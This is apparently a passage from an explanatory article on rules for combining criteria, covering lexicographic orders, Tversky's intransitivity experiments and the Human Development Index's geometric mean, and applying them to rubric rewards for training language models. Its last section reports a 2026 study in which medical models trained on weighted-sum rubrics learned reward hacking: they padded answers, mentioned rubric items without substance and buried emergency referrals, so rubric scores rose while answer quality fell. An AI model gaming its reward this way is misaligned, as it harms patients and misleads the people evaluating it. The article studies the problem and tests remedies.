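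In all these tasks, people infer a fact, and ignoring a cue may not make them less accurate if the other cues already carry the same information. Keeney and Raiffa, by contrast, were writing about preferences. For the tenant, a short journey is part of what makes a flat good, so she loses something when she ignores it. A referral in the fever example is likewise part of a good answer, and no other item can replace it as evidence. The success of take-the-best in predicting city sizes is therefore weak support for judging answers by one criterion.

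### Weights that reproduce a strict order

Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, in *Fast, frugal and fit* (2002), worked out when a lexicographic rule and a weighted sum give the same results. With pass/fail criteria in order of importance, they always agree if each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones:

wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₙ

In the fever example, the referral needed more weight than the other four items together. Here, every item must outweigh all the items ranked below it combined. With weights that steep, a weighted sum is equivalent to take-the-best on complete yes/no data. Where take-the-best predicted better than regression, its advantage therefore came from using different weights, not from avoiding addition.

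The smallest whole numbers that meet the condition are powers of two. For the five items of the fever rubric, they are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Answer A, which includes the referral, then wins with 24 of the 31 points to answer B's 15.

The weights grow quickly, however. With 30 strictly ordered items, the first weighs 2²⁹, or about 537 million, times as much as the last, and the first ten hold 99.9 percent of the points. The common 32-bit floating-point format can't record such totals exactly. Above 537 million, the values it can store are 64 apart, which is more than the 63 points the last six items are worth together.

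Steep weights also give some answers nearly equal rewards even though only one of them passes the first item. An answer that passes only the first item scores 536,870,912 points, and one that passes only the other 29 scores 536,870,911. The order is right, but as shares of the total both rewards are almost exactly 0.5. GRPO uses the sizes of the differences between rewards, so it would treat the two answers nearly alike in any group that also contained much better or worse ones.

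Most of the difficulty comes from ordering all 30 items strictly. Suppose a developer instead puts them into three tiers of ten and gives equal weight to the items within a tier. Weights of 121, 11 and 1 are enough for any item to outweigh all the items in lower tiers combined. But two failures in the top tier count twice as much as one, so the rule is no longer lexicographic within that tier.

### Continuous scores and tolerances

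When scores are continuous, ties almost never happen, so the first criterion decides nearly every comparison. A tenant who puts rent first would take a flat at £899 with a 50-minute journey over one at £900 with a 10-minute journey.

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of real numbers to alternatives can reproduce a lexicographic order over two continuous criteria, so no reward function can represent this order exactly. Suppose such numbers existed, with both criteria running from 0 to 1. At each level of the first criterion, an alternative scoring 1 on the second would need a higher number than one scoring 0, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different levels can't overlap, because a higher score on the first criterion always wins. Each interval contains a fraction, so every level would have a different fraction. But a continuous scale has more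 levels than there are fractions, so the numbers can't exist.

Actual scores take a limited number of values, so suitable weights do exist, but they grow even faster than with pass/fail items. If each criterion is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 100, each weight must be at least 101 times the next.

An obvious repair is to ignore small differences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' IQs differ by more than 3 points, the employer takes the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose there are three candidates:

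| | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 110 | 6 |
| y | 113 | 4 |
| z | 116 | 2 |

The employer prefers x to y and y to z on experience, because the candidates in each pair are only 3 points apart on intelligence. But z is 6 points ahead of x on intelligence, so the employer prefers z to x, and the preferences form a circle. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. As with the circles in ELECTRE, one number for each candidate can't represent these preferences.

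Tversky tried to produce such circles with real choices. He offered students these gambles, each of which paid nothing if they lost:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The chance of winning appeared only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when comparing a with e. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern and invited the eight who showed it to five weekly sessions, where they saw every pair 20 times. The first participant chose a over b in 75 percent of trials, b over c in 85 percent, c over d in 80 percent and d over e in 85 percent,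 but a over e in only 15 percent. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a circle of some kind, and Tversky judged five of these six cases statistically significant. When he explained transitivity, the principle that preferences should not run in circles, the participants were almost certain that their choices had respected it.

The statistics have been disputed ever since. According to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test in 1985, and their correction left one of the eight cases significant. More accurate methods raise that to three.

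Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object to using majorities at all. They imagine a professor who always chooses the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day. Her choices over several weeks can form a circle, although she ranks the places consistently each day. They tested whether changing but consistent rankings could explain Tversky's data, and could reject this explanation for only one of his eight participants. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using gambles for cash and for other prizes. Only one student's choices were inconsistent with such rankings, and only for the cash gambles.

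Even real circles need not come from a tolerance, because weighing differences against each other can also produce them. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, adding up functions of the differences guarantees a consistent order only if every function is a straight line. Using Tversky's data and four later experiments, Ranyard and colleagues compared a threshold model with a compensatory model, in which people weigh the difference in chances against the difference in prizes. The compensatory model did significantly better for about a fifth of the participants. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

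The dispute is about how people choose, so it doesn't make tolerances safer in a formal rule. A computer that applies the employer's rule to x, y and z will produce the circle every time. Fixed bands avoid the circle. If IQs from 110 to 112 count as one level and those from 113 to 116 as the next, x comes last, and y and z tie on intelligence, so y wins on experience. But a one-point difference between 112 and 113 now matters more than a three-point difference between 113 and 116.

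### The cost of requiring everything

A conjunctive rule has the same difficulty at each of its cut-offs. Flat A passes with limits of £900 and 34 minutes, but no flat passes if the time limit is 33 minutes. The rule also gives no credit for a near miss, so a flat that is one minute too far away fails just like one that is an hour too far away and costs twice as much.

In training, this means a policy may get no guidance while it is improving. Suppose its answers meet each of ten requirements 80 percent of the time, independently of one another. Only about 11 percent of answers then meet all ten. If a developer rewards only those answers, a group of eight contains no rewarded answer about 40 percent of the time, and the policy learns nothing from that group even if the judge makes no mistakes.

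Judges do make mistakes, and a rule that requires every item turns any one of them into a rejection. If a judge is right about each item with probability p, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes n items with probability pⁿ:

| Required items | Judge right 95% of the time | Judge right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
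| 30 | 21% | 74% |

If an answer must pass all ten items and the judge is 95 percent accurate on each, about four in ten perfect answers fail. A sum of ten equally weighted items would give a perfect answer 0.95 on average, and each wrong verdict would lower its score by 0.1. The four-in-ten figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If they tend to fall on the same answers, more perfect answers pass, up to 95 percent, and if no answer gets more than one error, only half pass.

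In return, the conjunctive rule rarely accepts a bad answer. An answer that fails one of the ten items passes only if the judge misses that failure and gets the other nine right, which happens about 3 percent of the time. A disjunctive rule has the opposite weakness, because it accepts an answer that passes any one item. An answer that fails all ten has a 40 percent chance of being accepted because the judge passes at least one item by mistake.

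Allowing one failed item raises the acceptance rate for perfect answers from 60 to 91 percent, but it also lets through 65 percent of answers that actually fail one item. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts raises the judge's accuracy on each item to 99.3 percent, and 93 percent of perfect answers then pass all ten. This requires three times as many verdicts, and it helps much less if the judge repeats its mistakes.

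A shorter list of criteria requires less information. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a procedure by the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues that classified heart attack patients as high or low risk using at most three yes/no questions. It was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

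## The Human Development Index and the geometric mean

The geometric mean, which multiplies scores, allows less compensation than a weighted sum but more than a conjunctive rule. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, switched from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean in 2010. The economist Mahbub ul Haq created the index with Amartya Sen and others because they thought income alone was a poor measure of a country's development. It combines scores for health, education and income, with equal weight for each.

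### The change of 2010

Each score runs from 0 to 1. In 2010 the formulas for health (H) and income (Y) were:

H = (life expectancy − 20) / (83.2 − 20)

Y = ln(income / 163) / ln(108,211 / 163)

Income is national income per person, in dollars adjusted for local prices, and the logarithm makes an extra dollar count for more in a poor country. The education score (E) combines the average schooling of adults with the schooling that a child starting school can expect. The lower bounds stand for bare subsistence, and the upper bounds are the highest values observed since 1980. The old and new ways of combining the scores are:

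old HDI = (H + E + Y) / 3

new HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3)

Zimbabwe's scores were very uneven. *Human Development Report 2010*, whose lead author was Jeni Klugman, put life expectancy there at 47.0 years and income at $176 per person, only $13 above the lower bound. Adults had 7.2 years of schooling on average, and children could expect 9.2. The Democratic Republic of Congo had a higher income, $291, but much less schooling. Here are both countries under each formula, with the 2010 bounds throughout:

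| | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 0.427 | 0.519 | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| DR Congo | 0.443 | 0.347 | 0.089 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The arithmetic mean puts Zimbabwe ahead of Congo, because its lead in education is bigger than its deficits in health and income combined. The geometric mean puts it well behind, because its income score is less than a seventh of Congo's, while its education score is only one and a half times Congo's.

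Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, gave UNDP's reasons for the change. The old formula gave a dimension the same priority regardless of how much of it a country already had. They thought some compensation was reasonable, since education or money can partly make up for a disability that impairs communication. But schooling is of little use to someone who is starving, so they wanted a formula between full compensation and none.

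They also pointed to the technical advantage that multiplying every country's score on one dimension by the same factor doesn't change the ranking by geometric mean. A new upper bound on life expectancy therefore requires no correction to the weights, whereas the tenant comparing flats had to correct hers when a withdrawn flat narrowed the range of rents. A new lower bound can change the ranking, because it shifts the scores instead of only multiplying them by a common factor.

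### What a lost point costs

Under the arithmetic mean, the trade-off rate between two scores is constant, as in any weighted sum. The rate under the geometric mean follows from taking logarithms:

ln HDI = (ln H + ln E + ln Y) / 3

A small loss d in health lowers ln H by about d/H, and a small gain g in income raises ln Y by about g/Y. The two cancel when

g = d × (Y / H)

The rate therefore depends only on the ratio of the two scores. When health is 0.2 and income is 0.8, offsetting a lost point of health takes four points of income. When the scores are reversed, it takes a quarter of a point. If the dimensions have unequal weights, the weights become exponents, and the rate is also multiplied by the ratio of the weights.

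For larger losses, halving one score requires doubling another to keep the geometric mean the same. The sustainability consultants Prado and Dunn (2018) describe partial compensation as having a limit past which no amount of money makes up for environmental damage. The geometric mean has such a limit only when scores have a ceiling. If no score can exceed 1 and one of three is 0.05, the mean can't exceed 0.05^(1/3), or about 0.37, even if the other two are perfect.

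That ceiling rises quickly with the number of criteria. An alternative that scores 0.05 on one of thirty equally weighted criteria and 1 on the rest has a geometric mean of 0.905, so it beats one that scores 0.9 on everything. With a long rubric, the geometric mean would therefore penalize a single very low score less than it does with the HDI's three dimensions.

### Fifty cents for a year of life

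The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, worked out what the new formula implied about the value of living longer. One more year of life expectancy raises the health score by 1/63.2, and one more dollar raises the income score by about 1/(6.5 × income). Combining these with the rate above gives the income that offsets the loss of one year:

value of a year = income × ln(income / 163) / (life expectancy − 20)

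For Zimbabwe this is 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about 50 cents. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, puts the value of an extra year of life expectancy there at $0.51, less than 0.3 percent of the country's income per person. A policy that raised annual income by 52 cents a head and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised Zimbabwe's HDI. He puts the value at $5.51 in Liberia, the next lowest, and at about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest valuation was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's.

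With the same bounds, the arithmetic mean would have valued an extra year of life at about 10 percent of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. The implied value of schooling rose, and *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) describes it as many times the economic return.

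The index places a low monetary value on an extra year of life in Zimbabwe because of the same property that UNDP wanted. With a geometric mean, an equal gain raises the index most when it goes to the criterion with the lowest score, even if that criterion is not the most important. Zimbabwe's income score was by far the lowest of its three, so the formula gave much more value to extra income than to better health.

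Francisco Rodríguez, the head of research for the 2010 report, replied to Ravallion and to two other critics, William Easterly and Laura Freschi. In *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010), he argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they value, rather than welfare, so its trade-offs do not put a value on life. He said the trade-offs differ hugely between rich and poor countries because extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities once people have food, shelter and clothing. He also defended letting the trade-offs vary, arguing that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should give health more priority than before, which a constant rate would not allow.

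Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that UNDP could not call trade-offs irrelevant when it had changed the formula because the old trade-offs were constant. He agreed that trade-offs should vary, but thought other formulas could achieve this with fewer side effects.

Rodríguez's argument explains the high figures in rich countries better than the low ones in poor countries. Even as a statement about capabilities, the claim that 51 cents a year does as much for Zimbabweans as a year of life is hard to believe. The figure also depends heavily on the lower bound for income, which Ravallion (2011) thought was arguably too high. UNDP later reduced it from $163 to $100 (*Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index*, reposted by the education company BYJU'S in 2018). With that bound and the other 2010 figures unchanged, a year of life in Zimbabwe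 would have been worth about $3.70, seven times as much. Klugman and Kovacevic had themselves warned that the choice of minimum matters under the new formula, since a country at the minimum on any indicator gets an index of zero. Zimbabwe's 2010 index would have been zero if its income had been $13 lower, regardless of its schooling and life expectancy.

The two sides also disagreed about the new formula's effect on Africa. Rodríguez calculated that the region's average HDI was 62.3 percent of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1 percent under the old one, and he considered the difference small. Ravallion replied that scores in the poorest countries had fallen considerably. Both can be right. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same scores, so the world average fell too, and Africa's score relative to it changed less than the score itself.

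### From the average to the minimum

The two means belong to one family, the power means. For n positive scores with equal weights, the power mean with exponent p is

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, M is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. For any given p, offsetting a small loss on criterion 1 requires a gain on criterion 2 that is (x₂/x₁)^(1−p) times as large.

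One alternative scores 0.6 on each of three criteria, and another scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Every power mean gives the first one 0.6. The last column shows how many points on the second criterion would offset each point lost on the third, for small changes.

| p | Mean | Score of (1, 0.75, 0.05) | Cost of a point on the weakest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 0.600 | 1 |
| 0.5 | | 0.485 | 3.9 |
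| 0 | geometric | 0.335 | 15 |
| −1 | harmonic | 0.134 | 225 |
| −∞ | minimum | 0.050 | no gain is enough |

Someone who wants less compensation than a sum allows therefore does not have to use the geometric mean. One way to choose p is to ask what equal score on every criterion would be as good as a given uneven set. If a person considers (1, 0.75, 0.05) about as good as 0.485 on everything, that answer matches p = 0.5, though their answers about other sets may match a different value.

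Ravallion's proposed replacement for the HDI uses this freedom. It is one of a group of indices by Satya Chakravarty that raise each score to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion's version also dropped the logarithm on income without any ethical argument. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) found that Chakravarty's indices had more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, while the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. Zambrano traced each fault to a specific assumption and showed how to build an index without them.

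### Pass/fail items and floors

On pass/fail items, as in the fever example, a single failure makes the geometric mean zero, so it acts as a conjunctive rule.

A common repair is a floor, a small positive number that replaces any lower score. With a floor of 0.05 and pass/fail items, the geometric mean becomes

0.05^f

where f is the failed items' share of the total weight. Answers now differ again, but their order depends only on f, so it is exactly the order that the weighted sum gives. In the fever example, answer A fails items with half the weight and gets 0.22. Answer B, which leaves out the referral, fails items with a third of the weight and gets 0.37. The kind answer wins again, and would win with any floor between 0 and 1. The floor changes only the distances between rewards.

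Graded scores restore the intended effect. Suppose the judge gives A 0.3 on each of its three weak items, because the answer is curt but not useless, and gives B 0.05 on the referral and 1 on everything else. B still scores higher under the weighted arithmetic mean, 0.68 to 0.65, but A scores higher under the weighted geometric mean, 0.55 to 0.37. If A's three weak items had also received 0.05, B would have won under both rules. The geometric mean penalises low scores on tone as well as on safety, and only the weights distinguish between them.

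AI evaluation already uses a floored geometric mean. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VAHBench*, tested whether AI agents could turn a written brief into a complete short drama on video, in 240 runs with 48 configurations of agent and model. The measure of basic quality is the geometric mean of three graded scores, each with a floor of 0.05:

- specification, which covers the requested format and contents;
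- consistency, such as whether a character keeps the same face;
- plausibility, which includes physical contact and sound.

A video with perfect scores on two of these dimensions and zero on the third gets 0.37 for quality, whereas an arithmetic mean would give 0.67. Within each dimension, however, Zhang and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the separate checks, so a good result on one check can fully offset a bad one on another.

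They then combine quality (Q) with completeness (C) and a score for the production process (P), which covers reliability and honest reporting:

S = 100 × C × Q^(3/4) × P^(1/4)

Halving completeness halves the total, while halving one of the three quality scores reduces it by only 16 percent, as long as the scores stay above the floor. With a GPT-5.6 model, the coding agent Codex averaged 0.574 for quality and Claude Code 0.538. But Codex delivered almost nothing, with a completeness of 0.052 against 0.725, and its total was 1.9 against 44.1. An arithmetic mean of quality and completeness would have given Codex 0.31, about half of Claude Code's 0.63.

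### Weights, scales and the choice of rule

In *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries* (2009), Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo object that people who build such indices usually choose weights to express importance, then use them as trade-off rates in a weighted sum. Munda and Nardo conclude that importance weights call for a non-compensatory rule, and they propose one. For each pair of countries, their rule adds up the weights of the dimensions that favour each country, as in ELECTRE I. It then selects the ranking whose ordering of all the pairs has the largest total weight in its favour.

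A geometric mean doesn't answer their objection, because its weights are also exchange rates, in percentages instead of points. If health has twice the weight of income, a 1 percent fall in the health score cancels a 2 percent rise in the income score. Voting avoids exchange rates but ignores the size of differences. Congo beats Zimbabwe by two dimensions to one, and if Zimbabwe's income had been a dollar above Congo's, Zimbabwe would have won by the same margin. A ranking also can't show whether a country has improved since last year unless it overtakes another. Index builders can instead keep a compensatory rule and choose the weights by comparing swings.

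How much the choice of rule matters also depends on the scales and weights. Martin and Mazzotta (2018), in *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compared four methods on an invented problem with four equally weighted criteria. Global scaling sets the ends of each scale at the worst and best possible values, and local scaling sets them at the worst and best among the alternatives. The first four columns below give the globally scaled scores, and the last column adds their geometric mean for comparison.

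| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average, global scaling | Average, local scaling | Geometric mean, global scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 63 | 66 | 0 |
| a₂ | 74 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 36 | 20 | 30 |
| a₃ | 55 | 75 | 30 | 75 | 59 | 54 | 55 |
| a₄ | 100 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 58 | 47 |

Changing only the scaling moves first place from a₄ to a₁. The third method, the analytic hierarchy process, also put a₁ first. The fourth, compromise programming, squares each alternative's distances from an ideal alternative, so large shortfalls count disproportionately. It put the balanced a₃ first, as the geometric mean does.

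Local scaling would be a poor choice with a geometric mean because it gives the worst alternative on each criterion a zero. Alternatives a₁, a₂ and a₄ would all score zero overall, and a₃ would win because it is never the worst. Similarly, a developer who rescales rubric scores this way within each group of answers before multiplying them would give zero to every answer that came last on any criterion.

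Martin and Mazzotta then applied the four methods to a published study of land use in southern Botswana, with 14 indicators of what the land provides. With equal weights, global and local scaling ranked communal livestock grazing first, while the analytic hierarchy process and compromise programming ranked wildlife management areas first. With the weights that the original study derived from local stakeholders, all four methods gave the same complete ranking, with communal grazing first. Communal grazing came first in 23 of the 24 results from those weights and five variations on them.

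In this case, the methods disagreed about the winner mainly when the weights were equal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of compensation, because the methods also treat scales and weights differently. For example, compromise programming squares the weights along with the distances. Groundwater had six times the weight of cultural benefits in the original study, and squaring raised that to 36 times.

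## A medical model trained on a weighted-sum rubric

A policy rewarded with a weighted sum can learn to make up for a failed criterion by earning points wherever they are easiest to get. In 2026, two teams reported medical models whose rubric scores rose while judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The teams disagree about how much the weighted sum contributed to this result.

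### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out what has become the standard method. They had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, working from a reference answer. The average rubric had seven or eight pass/fail items. They used GRPO to train a small policy model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In what they call explicit aggregation, the reward is the total weight of the items passed divided by the total weight of all items. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, Important items 0.7, Optional items 0.3 and Pitfall items 0.9. An answer passes a Pitfall item by avoiding a common mistake.

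Under the instructions for writing the medical rubrics, an answer missing an Essential item is invalid, but in the weighted sum, one Important item and one Optional item together make up for a missing Essential one. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two Essential items (the formula and the safe dose), three Important ones, one Optional one and one Pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that passes everything except the safe dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the formula and the safe dose and avoids the pitfall, but misses the Important and Optional items, gets 0.55.

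In the alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This method did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues write that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle, and they leave the choice to practitioners.

They also found that training on more of the rubric helped. Policies trained on Essential items alone scored 34.9 percent on HealthBench, compared with 37.2 percent for those trained on the full rubrics. Removing the importance labels did not lower the score, which was 38.8 percent. *Medmarks* (2026) describes HealthBench as 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. HealthBench also adds up weighted points, and *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a medical benchmark with a conjunctive rule, calls HealthBench's scoring "compensatory". Such a test is poorly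 suited to detecting a policy that satisfies minor criteria while missing a major one.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a preprint from September 2026, reports an experiment designed to detect this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection whose rubrics have around thirty items each. The reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts of a judge, Doubao-mini. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds.

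A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the trained models on two measures, both from 0 to 100:

- Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation.
- Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, a set of 34 that several physicians validated for critical behaviour such as emergency referrals. The researchers kept these out of training. Only about two apply to each conversation, which leaves little room for offsetting.

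In the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers retrained the 4B model and saved it every 50 steps, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

After training, the 4B model wrote almost four times as much as before. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the emergency referral not get lost in a wordy reply. In another conversation, the advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters. A trained model can pass the item for including a referral and still bury the referral in a long reply, whereas answer B in the invented fever example had no referral at all.

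The researchers also showed pairs of answers to two judges without any rubric. Among the medical pairs that each judge decided consistently, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 66 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94 percent. No physician judged the trained models' answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average physician reached 0.65. On criteria about complex responses, its agreement was only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size. Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family as the training judge, measured a fall in appropriateness of 8.2 points instead of 28.1.

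### What the sum pays for

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's answer passes item i, and let W be the total weight. Under a weighted sum with positive weights, raising pᵢ by one percentage point adds 0.01 × wᵢ/W to the expected reward, regardless of the item's difficulty or the results on other items. Deciding how urgently a patient needs care therefore earns the same reward as reminding her to drink water if the two items have equal weight. A small model often gets the clinical reasoning behind the first item wrong but can already write the reminder, so the easier items give the quickest gain. The researchers present this as an argument about the reward, not a proof of what GRPO will do.

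GRPO gives easy items a further advantage, because an item affects the update only if some answers in the group pass it and others fail. An item that the policy passes 2 percent of the time has both passes and failures in only 15 percent of groups of eight answers, compared with 99 percent for an item that it passes half the time.

Before training the model, the researchers tested the argument on its answers to 300 clinical cases. They edited each answer in several ways and recorded how the reward changed. The table gives the average changes, on a scale of 100, for the weighted sum and two alternatives described below.

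| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important sentence, add a bare mention of something on the rubric's list, and score about six points higher. This is the clearest evidence that the reward let a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another, and it doesn't depend on anything that happened later in training.

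### Grouping items so that all must hold

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, applies the conjunctive rule within groups of rubric items. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the response receives the combined weight of the group's items if it passes and nothing if it fails. A simpler version keeps the items' original wording, omits the failure clauses and tells the judge that every item in a group must hold.

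The effect on incentives follows from a short calculation. Suppose a group has n items and a combined weight v. If the answer passes each item independently of the others, the group's expected contribution to the reward is

(v/W) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A small increase in p₁ raises this by the following amount per unit of probability:

(v/W) × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

The first factor is the group's share of the weight, and the rest is the probability that all the other items hold. If the items aren't independent, the group's expected contribution is (v/W) × p₁ × (probability that the others hold, given that item 1 does). In either case, raising the chance of passing item 1 adds more to the expected score when the rest of the group is likely to hold.

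A rubric might have thirty equally weighted items, five of them in one group. Under a weighted sum, each unit of pass probability on any item adds 1/30, or 0.033, to the expected reward. A grouped reward gives credit for the five items only if all of them pass, so the gain from one item depends on the other four. If the policy passes each of those four half the time, the gain is (5/30) × 0.5⁴, or about 0.010. If it passes each of them 90 percent of the time, the gain is 0.109. The gain is the same under both rewards when the pass rate on the other four is about 67 percent. Grouping therefore lowers the reward for isolated mentions and raises it for completing a group that the policy already mostly passes.

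A drawback of the same formula is that a critical item also adds little to the reward when the rest of its group is failing, so deleting it lowers the reward only slightly. This probably explains why removing the key advice lowered the grouped reward by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 for ProRubric's. Because the untrained answers failed most of their items, many groups already added nothing to the reward. On these answers, grouping did more to reduce the reward for padding than to penalize the omission of vital content.

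### The controls

To find the cause of the collapse, the researchers trained the 4B model with many variants of the reward. The results are averages over three seeds, except those for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| *Same items, combined differently* | | | |
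| Grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| *ProRubric and its variants* | | | |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| All items in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| *Weighted sum with other changes* | | | |
| Shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
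| New item weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping the items without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost. Results varied between seeds, but the worst grouped run scored higher than the best weighted-sum run (31.9 against 28.4). A holistic score, as in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, recovered 10.7 points. Both results held in the 8B model, which scored 47.6 with the holistic score, 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

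Strict conjunction was not essential. Grading each group from 0 to 3 worked about as well as pass or fail, and a holistic score lets the judge offset weaknesses with strengths. In all the successful variants, the judge no longer scores every item separately for a program to add up. The cause is therefore harder to isolate, because the judge is also answering a different question. A judge who rates a whole answer may mark it down for padding even if no item mentions padding. A cleaner test of the arithmetic alone would keep the verdicts on single items and multiply them within each group.

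Putting every item into one group matched ProRubric on appropriateness but gave lower coverage. In about two thirds of the groups of eight answers, all eight received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO.

The other controls rule out less than they seem to. In the control for answer length, the researchers halved the maximum length, which cut the average by 42 percent and left appropriateness almost unchanged. But these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the runs with much shorter answers had much higher appropriateness. In a separate blind test that capped both models at 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's medical answers over the weighted sum's in 83 percent of decided pairs, so length can't explain the whole difference between those two models.

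The researchers changed the weights by tripling those of critical items, giving formatting and duplicate items no weight, and penalising needless tests. A few minor items could still make up for a missed critical one. The control therefore shows that a moderate correction failed, but it did not test weights that make critical items outweigh all the others. Later sections cover rewards that put essential items first and better ways of choosing weights.

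The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model. Small penalties lowered the weighted sum's coverage without restoring appropriateness. The largest, with a coefficient of 0.04, brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but left coverage only 1.8 points above the untrained model, so the policy had learned little. ProRubric led the weighted sum by 11.1 points at a coefficient of 0.005, by 20.1 at 0.01 and by 4.3 at 0.04. The researchers had specified in advance that the lead should be at least 10 points at 0.005 and at least 5 at 0.04, so the result at 0.04 fell short. They then limited their claim to settings where the policy still learns, and acknowledge that they chose this limit after seeing the results.

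Another control suggests that the data did not cause ProRubric's low appropriateness score. The researchers trained a model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, without any reinforcement learning. Its appropriateness was 66.3, well above both the untrained model and ProRubric, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of six answers by rubric score optimises far less strongly than 300 steps of GRPO, and here it did not lower appropriateness. However, the 8B version of the imitation model lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science questions.

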